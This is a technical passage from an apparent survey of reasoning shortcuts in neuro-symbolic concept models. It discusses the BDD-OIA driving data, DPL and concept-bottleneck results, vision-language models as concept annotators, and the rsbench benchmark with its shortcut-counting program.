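The standard deviation between runs was at most 6 points for all concept and label scores except the label score of SL with prototypes, where it was 11. The models trained on labels alone had a label accuracy of 50%, the same as a constant answer would get on this test set. They failed to learn the task, so their poor concepts aren't evidence of a reasoning shortcut. Pretraining with altered copies of the nine objects produced nearly the same concepts as prototypes, so the gain from prototypes is mostly in the labels.

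DPL's scores are odd in another way. If the errors were random, a concept accuracy of 94% would leave all 18 shapes and colours correct in only a third of the inputs, yet 99% of the labels were correct. Most of the errors must therefore not change the rule's output. For example, the detector might list the objects in an image in a different order from the annotations.

When a concept has no labelled examples, the method places its prototype at a random point around the average of the known ones, usually no farther from that average than the farthest known prototype. With one concept unlabelled, DPL's concept F1 fell from 94 to 65, and with two it fell to 42. SL's fell to 73 and 55. If every concept formed its own cluster, the last of three colours would be identifiable by elimination, so these drops show that training doesn't reliably produce the clusters that the proposition assumes.

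### Driving images

The BDD-OIA experiment used 126 frames annotated with all 21 concepts, with at least six positive examples of each. Each concept has its own small network, which takes the detector's features for the frame as input. DPL was the only method tested. Concept collapse is a score from 0 to 100 that rises as the model merges more concepts.

| Training | Label accuracy | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Concept collapse |
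|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving actions only | 77 ± 1 | 61 ± 4 | 8 ± 13 | 82 ± 13 |
| Concept labels for the annotated frames | 76 ± 1 | 53 ± 5 | 11 ± 17 | 51 ± 15 |
| Pretraining on the annotated frames | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 7 | 5 ± 13 | 85 ± 4 |
| Prototypes | 63 ± 5 | 41 ± 8 | 16 ± 15 | 35 ± 11 |

Prototypes reduced collapse by more than half and doubled concept F1, but only to 16, which is still very low, and the model predicted the driving actions much worse than before. The spread of concept F1 is nearly the same for every method and often larger than the average. It may therefore reflect differences between the 21 concepts rather than between runs, in which case the paper doesn't show how reliable the gain is. Concept accuracy, which was 60% with prototypes and 82% with pretraining, isn't informative here because a model that predicted every concept absent would be right about 88% of the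 time on the training frames.

The paper lists several properties of the data that make the task hard. Six of the 21 concepts occur in fewer than 2% of the training frames. Some frames have both "move forward" and "stop" as correct actions. In others, the annotators marked a rider who had already left the scene and is visible only in earlier frames of the video. They also marked pedestrians as present only if the car stopped because of them, so "pedestrian" can be marked as absent in a frame that shows both a red light and people crossing the road.

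These properties violate the separability assumption. No embedding of a single frame can separate two concept values that look the same. Another problem is that the "absent" prototype averages frames that have nothing in common except that one object is missing. More than 85% of the labelled examples for a typical concept are "absent" examples.

The prototype model's concept predictions stayed stable as the share of frames without concept labels grew, while those of an ordinary DPL model with the same 126 annotated frames got worse. Galván-López and colleagues leave driving images to future work, so no independent test of this result exists. Marconato and colleagues, who include prototypes in their survey of strategies, conclude that finding an effective remedy that doesn't need much annotation "remains an open problem".

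## Driving scenes: concept labels on real images

Concept labels for handwritten digits are easy to collect and almost always right, and a few can be enough. In BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images, people annotated every training frame, but many of their annotations are incomplete. Training on these labels improves the model's concepts but makes its predicted driving actions worse.

### Frames, actions and reasons

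Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, selected 22,924 five-second clips from a larger set of driving videos, each with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Crowdworkers marked which of four actions were possible (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and which of 21 reasons applied. Models normally receive only the last frame of each clip. The usual split, given in *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021), is 16,082 images for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing.

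A neuro-symbolic model treats the 21 reasons as yes-or-no concepts and derives the actions from them. In their 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues used these rules for left turns:

can turn = on the left-turn lane, or the light allows it, or the car in front is turning left

cannot turn = no lane on the left, or an obstacle on the left lane, or a solid line on the left

turn left = can turn and not cannot turn

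Right turns have rules of the same form, with six concepts of their own. The other nine concepts determine whether to move forward (green light, traffic to follow, clear road) or stop (red light, traffic sign, car, person, rider, other obstacle). Further rules forbid moving forward and stopping at the same time, and make "road is clear" the opposite of "there is an obstacle".

### What the actions leave open

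Seven of the 64 combinations of the six left-turn concepts lead to a left turn. Any of the three permitting concepts can replace the others, and the network never has to predict the three forbidding concepts, because marking all six as absent also gives "no left turn". Four of the 21 concepts are enough to produce every combination of actions that the rules allow. The network can predict "road is clear" whenever the car may move forward, "rider" whenever it must stop (including at every red light), and one permitting concept for each turn.

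Left turns, right turns and the choice between forward and stop have no concepts in common, so a correct answer on one doesn't constrain the concepts of another. Predicting all four actions therefore doesn't help in the way that predicting both a sum and a product does.

Marconato and colleagues count the optimal concept maps as

7⁷ · 280²⁸⁰ · (7⁷ · 57⁵⁷)²

which is about 10⁹⁰³. The formula multiplies the options for the three groups of concepts, as if the network processed each group separately. Their network predicts all 21 concepts from one list of features, so it could also let the left lane determine what it reports about the traffic light, and the true number is far larger.

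Wrong concepts can lead to wrong decisions once the rules change. The study's example is an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. If its network had learned to classify pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance would not stop for people in the road during an emergency.

### Scores with and without concept labels

Marconato and colleagues tested only DPL on this task because it is the only one of their three methods that guarantees predictions consistent with the rules. Faster R-CNN, an object detector already trained on annotated photographs and driving images, extracted 2,048 features from each frame, and a small network turned these into the 21 concepts.

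The experiment compared DPL with two baselines. In the first, the network learned from concept labels alone, and DPL then applied the rules without changing the network. The second is a concept-bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and then computes the labels with a learned layer instead of fixed rules. Its design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022), which added nine units without concept labels to the 21 labelled ones. The table gives averages over ten runs.

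| Training | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPL, actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DPL with entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DPL with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DPL with concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only, then frozen | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept-bottleneck model | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised DPL's concept F1 by 21 points and lowered its label F1 by about three. The standard deviation is at most 0.3 for every score except the concept F1 of DPL trained on actions alone, where it is 6.2, evidently because different runs ended in different shortcuts.

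A concept F1 of 60 is less impressive than it sounds. Sawada and Nakamura report only 34.2 for their own model, which scores 62.1 in the evaluation by Marconato and colleagues, probably because that evaluation also gives credit for recognising that a concept is absent. If so, a network that always marked every concept as absent would score about 47, based on the concept frequencies that Xu and colleagues published. DPL trained on actions alone would then score lower than this network, and adding the entropy term would only raise it to about the same score.

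The entropy term helped even though it suits these data poorly. The rarest concept occurs in 0.7% of the clips and the most common in 34%, so the term is about 0.56 instead of 0 for a network that reads every frame correctly. The gain of nearly nine points probably comes from the network using more of the 21 concepts, as it did with digits.

In the confusion matrices for the training set, each row is a true combination of concepts and each column is a predicted one. With DPL alone, all the true combinations for some actions collapse into a single column. With concept labels, the predictions lie much closer to the diagonal for every action except turning left.

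The model also predicts these collapsed concepts with high confidence. In their 2024 work on ensembles, Marconato and colleagues trained DPL on BDD-OIA again and got a label F1 of 72, a concept F1 of 34 and a concept calibration error of 0.84. Their ensemble reduced the calibration error to 0.58 without any concept labels, while an ordinary ensemble reduced it only to 0.79. With their ensemble, they report much smaller errors for separate groups of concepts, from 0.02 for left turns to 0.14 for forward and stop. These groups together cover all 21 concepts, so the overall error can't be the average of the group errors, and the two figures must measure different things. Even at 0.58, the ensemble gives a user some warning about which concepts to distrust, but it doesn't correct them.

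### Why the actions get worse

One possible explanation is that the two losses interfere with each other during training. The frozen baseline tests this because its network is not trained on the actions. If interference were the main problem, this network should learn better concepts than DPL with concept labels, and the rules should then produce better actions. Instead, its concept F1 is nearly the same (60.3 against 60.5) and its label F1 is 3.4 points lower. Training on the actions therefore helps, and the conflict must be between the concept labels and the action labels themselves.

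The annotations often contradict the actions. Sawada and Nakamura show a frame whose only annotated concept is a car as an obstacle, while the possible actions are stopping, turning left and turning right. The rules don't allow either turn, because the annotators marked nothing that permits one. Another frame has the same single concept, but its only action is stopping. No rule can get both frames right, since their concepts are identical and their actions differ. These frames violate the assumption behind the shortcut counts that the concepts determine the label.

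Part of the problem is that, as mentioned in the last section, pedestrians are marked only when they are a reason to stop. The training images show eight pedestrians on average, yet only 163 of the 22,924 clips have the annotation "obstacle: person". Some of the published counts look wrong, with 5,255 clips listing a rider as an obstacle and only 233 listing a car, so some rows of the table may have been swapped. But even if the true count for people were 5,255, that would be less than a quarter of the clips. A network that reports a person in every frame that shows one would therefore score poorly.

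### Left turns without a reason

Left turns are affected most. The next table compares how often annotators marked each action as possible with how often they marked a concept that permits or requires it. The table combines turns and lane changes, as the data set does.

| Action | Times marked as possible | Reasons marked in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 12,491 | 16,132 |
| Stop or slow down | 10,432 | 13,026 |
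| Turn left | 5,902 | 1,404 |
| Turn right | 6,541 | 12,264 |

A left turn needs at least one permitting concept, but about three quarters of the left turns have none annotated. Errors in the published table may exaggerate the gap between left and right, since the counts differ so much (154 left-turn lanes and 6,081 right-turn lanes). But Marconato and colleagues found that the missing labels also affected training, where the model learned to predict the unmarked concepts as absent.

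A simplified example shows how the two losses share the blame. Suppose that all frames that allow a left turn look alike to the network, that only one concept can permit the turn, and that annotators marked it in 24% of these frames. The action label pushes the concept's probability p towards 1, and the concept labels push it towards 0.24. If the concept loss has weight λ, the total loss is lowest at

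p = (1 + 0.24λ) / (1 + λ)

Marconato and colleagues tried the weights 0.1, 1 and 5, for which p is 93%, 62% and 37%. At a weight of 5, the network marks the concept as absent and predicts no left turn. A network trained on concept labels alone gives the concept a probability of 24%. This fits the label scores in the experiment, which were highest for DPL without concept labels, lower for DPL with them and lowest for the frozen network.

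The failure on left turns could explain the whole 3.2-point drop in label F1. Label F1 is an average over four actions, so a loss of about 13 points on left turns alone would produce that drop. The published scores don't separate the actions, so this can't be checked.

### The loss of a useful shortcut

Correct concept labels might also make the predicted actions less accurate. Without them, DPL can use its 21 concept outputs to encode any evidence that predicts the actions. For example, none of the 21 concepts covers whether an oncoming car leaves enough time for a left turn, but a network could output "left-turn lane" whenever the scene as a whole suggests that turning is safe. Concept labels penalise this, even though it makes the actions more accurate.

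Sawada and Nakamura's experiments suggest that the labelled concepts leave out information needed to predict turns. A concept-bottleneck model with only the 21 labelled concepts had an average action F1 of 61.0, and adding nine unlabelled units raised it to 65.8. The scores for moving forward and stopping rose by less than two points, while those for the two turns rose from 43.1 to 52.5 and from 48.3 to 55.1. The extra units may supply information outside the 21 concepts, but they could also produce the same gain by making up for missing annotations.

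This freedom probably also explains how the concept-bottleneck model could match DPL's best concept F1 while losing less than one point of label F1. Its extra units can encode whatever the labelled concepts omit, and the weights that combine the concepts change with the image. But it lacks the guarantee that made DPL attractive, so it can predict stopping and moving forward at once.

Xu and colleagues found that annotated reasons improved the predicted actions. Their network predicts both from the same features without deriving the actions from the reasons, so a missing reason can't rule out a correct action. Concept labels become harmful when the action must be derived from concepts that are incomplete or wrongly annotated.

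A simple way to separate the explanations would be to leave the three concepts that permit a left turn out of the concept loss. If label F1 returned to about 71, missing annotations would be the main cause, but if it stayed near 68, the lost shortcut would be more likely. The 2023 study does not include this run.

### Other remedies on street scenes

Reconstruction worked poorly on digit images with 784 pixels. A colour BDD-OIA frame has 720 by 1,280 pixels, or about 2.8 million values. Sawada and Nakamura started with a design that included a decoder, but could not run it on these images with a 32-gigabyte graphics processor. They replaced the decoder with a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell whether a set of concept values and a set of image features come from the same image. The discriminator needs no concept labels and far less memory than the decoder.

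The replacement did not produce the intended concepts. Without concept labels, this model had a concept F1 of 9.8 on the paper's scale, compared with 29.2 for the plain concept-bottleneck model. A low score is expected when nothing ties the units to named concepts, but there was also mixing, with one unlabelled unit in the full model responding to traffic signs, signals and the car in front.

Processing each object separately is no easier. A detector can draw a box around a traffic light, but not around "road is clear" or "no lane on the left". The pedestrian concept also depends on whether the person is in the car's way, which the box alone doesn't show. Giving each concept its own network, as in the prototype experiments on driving images, doesn't solve this if every network receives features of the whole frame, because the network for "red light" can still respond to pedestrians.

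Even with dense concept labels, performance depends on the detector's earlier training. When Sawada and Nakamura kept the same concept labels but replaced Faster R-CNN with Inception-v3, a general image classifier, concept F1 fell from 34.2 to 16 and action F1 from 65.8 to 48.5. The network's attention no longer matched the objects that the concepts name.

Recent attempts with fewer labels, such as the prototypes of the last section, or with larger pretrained networks have not solved the problem. Researchers have also turned to simulated scenes, partly because BDD-OIA is unsuitable for systematically testing models on unfamiliar situations (*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, 2024). *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports that training a vision-language model on concept labels raised its concept accuracy on simulated scenes from 0% to 37%. Its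 accuracy was 32% on scenes that differed from the training data.

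## Vision-language models as concept annotators

BDD-OIA's annotators made 21 judgements on each of about 16,000 training frames, and many of the annotations are incomplete. A vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images together with text, can make the same judgements without training on the task. Its concept labels require little human effort, but they contain errors. If an error matches a reasoning shortcut, a model trained on the labels learns the shortcut.

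### Scores and questions

Some VLMs, such as CLIP, turn an image into one list of numbers and a text into another. Their training makes the two lists similar when the text describes the image. To look for a concept, a program compares the list u for the image with the list v for a description such as "a red traffic light":

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so one has to either choose a threshold to turn it into a yes-or-no label or train on the score itself. The method is fast because each image and each description passes through the network only once.

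One way to label concepts with a vision-language model (VLM) is to show it an image, ask whether the image contains, for example, a red traffic light, and record the answer. For BDD-OIA this takes about 338,000 questions. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text, also draws a box around each match and gives it a confidence score.

Training then uses the concept-supervision loss from the four-symbol puzzle, with the vision-language model's answers in place of the true values. When the labels are similarity scores, the network learns to reproduce those scores.

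### Machine labels against human labels

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared human labels with labels from CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3, a small chat model that accepts images. The images came from Shapes3d (simple computer-generated scenes, 42 concepts), CelebA (celebrity faces, 39 concepts) and CUB (birds, 112 concepts). The table gives precision, the percentage of "present" labels that are correct, and recall, the percentage of present concepts that the annotator found.

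| Annotator | Shapes3d: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

Every Shapes3d image has five of the 42 concepts: a floor colour, a wall colour, and the object's colour, size and shape. Random labels would therefore have a precision of about 12%, and LLaVA-Phi3's precision was no higher. Grounding DINO's scores imply that it reported roughly 18 concepts per image instead of five. The VLMs can surely identify colours and shapes in general, but the authors suspect that these artificial images differ too much from their training data.

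The good results on birds need a caveat, because the prompt for LLaVA-Phi3 named the true class of the image (on CUB, the species) before each question. The model could therefore answer from general knowledge about the species without using the image. On a driving task, the equivalent would be telling the model that the car must stop and then asking about a red light. If the model infers the light from the action, its labels support the shortcut.

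These numbers are for the annotators that methods used at the time, and current VLMs may do much better. Debole and colleagues left out larger models because of the cost, since Shapes3d alone requires two million questions. Their 2026 follow-up, described below, repeats the comparison of methods but again uses machine labels from CLIP and Grounding DINO.

### Good predictions from poor concepts

The same study then trained concept-bottleneck models, which use a learned linear layer instead of fixed rules. The table gives label F1 and a concept score, both from 0 to 100. The concept score measures how well the network ranks images that have a concept above those that don't.

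| Source of the concept labels | Shapes3d: label / concept | CelebA: label / concept | CUB: label / concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 / 99 | 95 / 75 | 69 / 91 |
| CLIP scores, used directly (LaBo) | 76 / 31 | 97 / 38 | 27 / 25 |
| CLIP scores, learned by a network (LF-CBM) | 96 / 31 | 99 / 41 | 68 / 25 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 52 / 24 | 98 / 32 | 60 / 79 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 54 / 17 | 95 / 51 | 66 / 43 |

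If the concept scores were the usual area under the ROC curve, those below 50 would be worse than guessing. LaBo scores 72 on Shapes3d in the follow-up but 31 in the earlier study, so the two studies evidently calculate the score differently, and only comparisons within one study are meaningful.

LF-CBM on Shapes3d shows the typical pattern of a shortcut, with a high label F1 of 96 and a low concept score of 31. The linear layer learns its own weights for the 42 concept scores, so it can use any information in them, whatever the concepts are called. This is known as leakage. A test on CelebA, where the task is to predict gender, measured leakage by predicting gender from the concepts least related to it and comparing the result with the same prediction from the true concepts. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage was 0.41 with human labels, 0.92 with Grounding DINO labels and 0.99 with LLaVA-Phi3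 labels. The prompt that named the gender may explain part of the last figure.

Fixed rules, unlike learned layers, can't adapt to what a network's concepts actually mean. If its "pedestrian" output means something else, the rules still require a stop, and the action is right only if the wrong concept happens to require a stop too. Errors in machine labels should therefore either make the predicted actions worse, as incomplete human labels did on BDD-OIA, or produce a shortcut. Debole and colleagues tested only learned layers, so their results don't show which effect would be larger with fixed rules.

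Rules may also tolerate fewer mistakes at test time. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) added random errors to up to half of the predicted concepts. Label accuracy fell less with a classifier that compares the whole list of concepts with each class's expected pattern than with a linear layer. By contrast, under a rule such as "stop if there is a red light", one wrong concept is enough to change the action.

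### Spirals that always turn clockwise

*Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt et al., 2024) tested eight VLMs on Bongard problems, 100 visual puzzles from 1970. Each puzzle has six simple drawings that share a property and six that share a contrasting one. In the test closest to annotation, the prompt named both properties and the VLM had to decide which one applied to each drawing. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified all 12 drawings correctly in only 30 puzzles.

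This way of counting is strict, because a model that classified 90% of drawings correctly would get all 12 right in 28% of puzzles if its errors were independent. But the errors were far from independent. In a puzzle about spirals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered "clockwise" for almost every drawing, although half of the spirals turn the other way. If these answers were used as concept labels, they would merge two concepts into one.

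Another puzzle asks whether a circle is to the left or right of a shape's cavity, as seen from inside the shape. The models' answers correlated strongly with the circle's position in the drawing, so they seem to have answered the easier question of where the circle was on the page. Models that were better at finding rules also weren't always better at applying them. OpenAI's o1 found the most rules when models had to work them out themselves, 43 of 100, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was better at classifying the drawings.

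The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and results on abstract drawings are weak evidence of error rates on photographs. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) repeats the classification test, with the true rule supplied, on the state-of-the-art models of its time. The 2026 test on simulated scenes, described at the end of the last section, is more relevant to driving.

### Random errors and systematic confusions

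Suppose an annotator gets each of the 21 driving concepts right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The probability that a frame has no wrong concept label is

0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34

so about two thirds of the frames contain at least one error. At 99% accuracy per concept, 81% of frames would be entirely correct, and reaching 90% would take an accuracy of 99.5%.

Annotation errors affect rare concepts most. The rarest concept in BDD-OIA occurs in 0.7% of the clips. An annotator with a 5% error rate, whether the concept is present or absent, would mark it as present in 5.6% of the clips, and only 12% of those marks would be correct.

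A network can learn the right concepts even if some labels are randomly wrong. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and the network can't predict which ones. Its concept loss is then lowest when it gives a concept a 95% probability where it is present and 5% where it is absent, so the more probable value is still the correct one. A flexible network may memorise individual errors, but this is harder with more images.

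Suppose the annotator labels every pedestrian as a red light and makes no other errors. If 10% of frames show a pedestrian but no red light, two of the 21 concept labels are wrong in each of those frames.

| | Random errors | Pedestrians labelled as red lights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct concept labels | 95% | 99% |
| Frames with all 21 labels correct | 34% | 90% |
| Correct "pedestrian" labels in frames with a pedestrian but no red light | 95% | 0% |
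| Reading of a pedestrian with the lowest concept loss | Pedestrian | Red light |

The second annotator scores far better on the first two measures, but its labels train the network to use the shortcut. The loss on the actions can't correct this, because the car has to stop in both cases. Without machine labels, the shortcut was one of many solutions, and a network might not have learned it. With them, the shortcut has a lower loss than correct readings, and more images only strengthen the preference for it.

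A concept map a describes the annotator's errors by giving its labels for each combination g of true concepts. Training on these labels requires α(g) = a(g) instead of α(g) = g. If a preserves every task label, a network can fit both the concept and task losses perfectly with the wrong concepts. If a changes some task labels, no network can fit both, and the drop in task label accuracy at least reveals a problem.

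### Filtering by confidence and by rules

The simplest filter keeps only confident labels. VLG-CBM discards Grounding DINO's detections with a confidence below 0.15, but its concept scores on Shapes3d and CelebA were still among the lowest. These tests included no run without the filter, so its effect is unknown. Filtering also works only if confidence tracks accuracy. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration errors between 0.77 and 0.89 (0 is best) for LaBo, which uses CLIP's scores directly. Even with a well-calibrated annotator, the filter wouldn't remove confusions that the annotator makes with high confidence.

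Rules can also filter machine labels, by discarding any set that contradicts the known task label. In two-bit parity, an annotator that reads each digit correctly 95% of the time gets both digits right in 90.25% of pairs, one wrong in 9.5% and both wrong in 0.25%. A single error changes the parity, so the rule removes every pair with one error, and 99.7% of the digits in the remaining pairs are correct. But if the annotator always swaps 0 and 1, the parity doesn't change, so the rule removes nothing and every label is wrong.

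The closest test is Yang and colleagues' abductive learning experiment on digit addition, where even a weak pretrained network was enough to guide the choice of concept labels. That network was a small digit classifier, not a VLM.

Rules can also reject correct labels if the annotator and the rules define a concept differently. BDD-OIA marks a person only as a reason to stop, while a VLM asked about pedestrians would also report those on the pavement. The rules would then require a stop in frames where the car may drive on, and the filter would discard the VLM's correct answer. The VLM therefore has to be asked whether a person is in the car's way.

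### Modelling the noise

Instead of discarding doubtful labels, training can allow for errors. If the annotator gives the wrong answer with probability e, and the network gives a concept probability p, the machine label will be "present" with probability

p (1 − e) + (1 − p) e

Training compares this value, rather than p, with the machine labels. With e = 5%, a network that is certain a pedestrian is present predicts that the label will mark one 95% of the time. This matches the data, so the network no longer has to be uncertain itself.

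The error rate e is hard to find. In two-bit parity, a network that reads both digits correctly fits the machine labels at e = 5% exactly as well as a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 fits them at e = 95%. Choosing between the two requires either assuming that the annotator is usually right or checking some images by hand. An annotator that mistakes pedestrians for red lights but not the reverse also needs a separate error rate for each kind of mistake.

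Another approach makes training less sensitive to annotation errors. In the experiments in *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), noisy annotations lowered both label accuracy and concept quality, and a small group of concepts caused much of the damage. The remedy was sharpness-aware training, which favours networks whose loss stays low when their weights change slightly. At prediction time, each concept's entropy determined which concepts to correct first.

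A VLM can also check human labels. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) uses agreement between a VLM and human annotators to decide how much weight each example gets and when it enters training. If the two differ by one level on the rating scale, the training target keeps the human label but is softened towards the VLM's answer. The method might suit BDD-OIA, where annotators left out many reasons, but the paper tests it only on ratings of how engaged people appear.

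### A few hundred human labels

Sending uncertain cases to people has the strongest experimental support. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues start with 40 images that people have fully annotated and add 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. A Gaussian process predicts the concepts of all other images using embeddings from a pretrained network. It infers each concept from labelled images with similar embeddings and is more uncertain where there are few of them. This uncertainty determines which concepts people label next.

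The method resembles the prototypes discussed earlier but doesn't average the labelled images into one point. 7s with a crossbar can therefore lie far from 7s without one, as long as each group contains a labelled example.

The table gives concept F1 on the three earlier data sets and on Derma, a set of photographs of skin lesions. The row for machine labels shows the best of LaBo, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM on each data set.

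| Concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, all training images | 99 | 77 | 65 | 86 |
| Machine labels only | 57 | 58 | 42 | 79 |
| People, 340 images, ordinary network | 77 | 60 | 56 | 70 |
| People, 340 images, Gaussian process on CLIP embeddings | 91 | 69 | 67 | 82 |
| People, 340 images, Gaussian process on DINO embeddings | 89 | 65 | 66 | 89 |

On three of the four data sets, an ordinary network learned better concepts from 340 human-labelled images than any method learned from machine labels for the whole training set. On CelebA the gap was only two points. The Gaussian process raised the scores further, and its label F1 was no more than a point or two below that of full human annotation. On CUB it raised label F1 from 69 to 80 with CLIP and to 88 with DINO.

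DINO can't answer questions about concepts, yet its embeddings worked about as well as CLIP's. The gain must therefore come from human labels and good visual features, not from the VLM's answers about each image. A linear classifier on DINO embeddings did as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and Derma.

Machine annotation could still become more useful with better VLMs, especially if they label fewer images. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, 2026) uses a multimodal language model to name and annotate concepts on a selected subset of images, and reports better concept predictions than earlier concept-bottleneck models. But its concepts come from inside an already trained network, whereas a neuro-symbolic predictor needs the concepts used in its rules.

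## Shared benchmarks: the remedies side by side

The experiments so far used different tasks, code and amounts of annotation, so we can't rank the remedies by their scores. *rsbench*, a collection of tasks with known shortcuts, gives researchers a common basis for comparison. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* introduced it in 2024, together with a program that estimates how many shortcuts a task has.

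### The eight tasks

| Task | Input | Label | Example of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNMath | A row of handwritten digits | Results of several equations | Exchanging 3 and 4 when they occur only in 3 + 4 = 7 |
| MNIST-Half | Two digits from 0 to 4 | Their sum | Reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Two even or two odd digits | Their sum | Exchanging even and odd digits |
| MNLogic | A row of handwritten 0s and 1s | Whether a random logical formula holds | Exchanging 0 and 1 under XOR |
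| Kandinsky | Images of coloured shapes | Whether they share a pattern | Exchanging shape and colour |
| CLE4EVR | A rendered scene with several objects | Whether two objects match in colour and shape | Giving one object's properties to another |
| BDD-OIA | A dashcam image | Possible driving actions | Reading pedestrians as red lights |
| SDD-OIA | A rendered traffic scene | Possible driving actions | Reading pedestrians as red lights |

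SDD-OIA replaces the photographs of BDD-OIA with computer-generated scenes. Its generator first picks the driving actions, then picks concepts that lead to them under the rules, and then renders an image with those concepts. The labels therefore always follow from the concepts, unlike in BDD-OIA. The generator can also produce test scenes for changed rules, such as letting an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency.

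Two of the tasks have more shortcuts than their descriptions suggest. In CLE4EVR, the rule depends only on whether two objects match, so a network that calls every red object blue and every blue object red still predicts every label correctly. This contradicts the paper's claim that, once every colour and shape occurs in the training data, the only remaining shortcuts confuse one object with another.

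The Kandinsky rule has the same weakness. It depends only on whether the three colours or shapes in an image are all the same, all different, or two of a kind. The network can rename the colours in six ways and the shapes in six ways, and it can also swap colour with shape, so even if it processes each object separately, at least 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 maps fit every label. On average, these maps assign a third of the concepts correctly.

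### Counting shortcuts before training

The counting program, *countrss*, represents a concept map as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for every true concept value, a column for every learned one, and a single 1 in each row. For three bits, the table has six rows and six columns. Each learned bit must depend on exactly one true bit, which a smaller table records. For every combination of concept values in the training data, countrss adds the condition that the mapped concepts give the correct label. Together, these conditions form one logical formula, and each of its solutions is a concept map that fits the labels.

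A second program then counts the solutions, exactly for small tasks. For larger ones, countrss uses ApproxMC, which divides the solutions at random into small groups, counts one group and scales up the result. The estimate falls within a chosen margin with a chosen probability.

A hand count reproduces the published figures for three bits. There are six ways to match the learned bits to the true ones. Each learned bit can copy its matched true bit, flip it, always be 0, or always be 1, which gives 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates.

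| Training data | Maps that fit parity | Maps that fit AND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 384 | 384 |
| One combination | 192 | 48 if its label is 1, 336 if it is 0 |
| All eight combinations | 24 | 6 |

The paper describes the 24 and 6 as numbers of shortcuts, but both include the intended map. The 24 maps for parity combine the six orders of the bits with the four ways to flip an even number of them. The earlier counts were 4 for separate networks, because each network read a fixed bit, 1 for a shared network, and 65,536 for a joint extractor. A shortcut count therefore depends on the network design as well as the task. Users of countrss can add constraints, such as a fixed order of objects or known concept labels, to match their own design.

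The program countrss always assumes that the network processes concepts separately, so its count of reasoning shortcuts is too low for a network that predicts all concepts from one feature vector. Without this assumption, the table for SDD-OIA would need 2,097,152 rows, one for each combination of its 21 concepts, instead of 42. countrss also doesn't cover BDD-OIA.

For joint extractors, the paper's appendix gives a formula that also covers incomplete training data, but the formula is wrong as printed. On three-bit parity with complete data, it gives 4³² maps, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, although only 16,777,216 maps exist. The correct count multiplies one factor per combination. For a combination in the training data, the factor is the number of combinations with the same label. For a missing combination, it is the total number of combinations. If only 000 is missing, this gives 4⁷ × 8 = 131,072 maps,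 twice as many as with complete data.

Marconato and colleagues describe countrss and the answer set program from the four-symbol puzzle as complementary. countrss estimates how many shortcuts a task has, while the answer set program determines whether there are any.

### Scores without remedies

The benchmark paper tested five models on three of the tasks, with ten random seeds each. DPL and LTN received the rules but no concept labels. A concept-bottleneck model received concept labels for only 100 examples of the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9, 20 Kandinsky examples, and about 700 driving scenes. The other two were an ordinary neural network and a classifier on top of CLIP's image features. Neither has a concept layer, so the paper trained a linear classifier for each concept on the model's internal features and checked whether the model's prediction moved in that concept's direction.

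*Concept collapse* is the share of concept values that the model never predicts, out of all those that occur or that it predicts. The table gives label F1, concept F1 and collapse, all from 0 to 100. The last column gives label F1 on SDD-OIA with the changed rules for emergencies.

| Model | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kandinsky | SDD-OIA | SDD-OIA, changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 94 / 6 / 61 | 87 / 25 / 69 | 80 / 49 / 86 | 62 |
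| LTN | 66 / 5 / 70 | 77 / 35 / 0 | 82 / 46 / 81 | 72 |
| Concept-bottleneck model | 89 / 44 / 9 | 36 / 59 / 0 | 60 / 61 / 68 | 45 |
| Neural network | 57 / 7 / 29 | 72 / 33 / 17 | 93 / 44 / 43 | 47 |
| CLIP features | 62 / 4 / 48 | 99 / 32 / 0 | 90 / 43 / 23 | 81 |

LTN's collapse of 70 on MNIST-EvenOdd means it used three of the ten digits, as it did in the 2023 experiments. The concept-bottleneck model scored 44 there, close to the roughly 40 it would get by reading only its four labelled digits correctly. On Kandinsky, the four models without concept labels scored between 25 and 35 on concepts, close to the third that arbitrary names would give. The concept-bottleneck model learned better concepts there but predicted the labels poorly. The authors attribute this to its linear layer, which can't express a rule as complex as a shared pattern.

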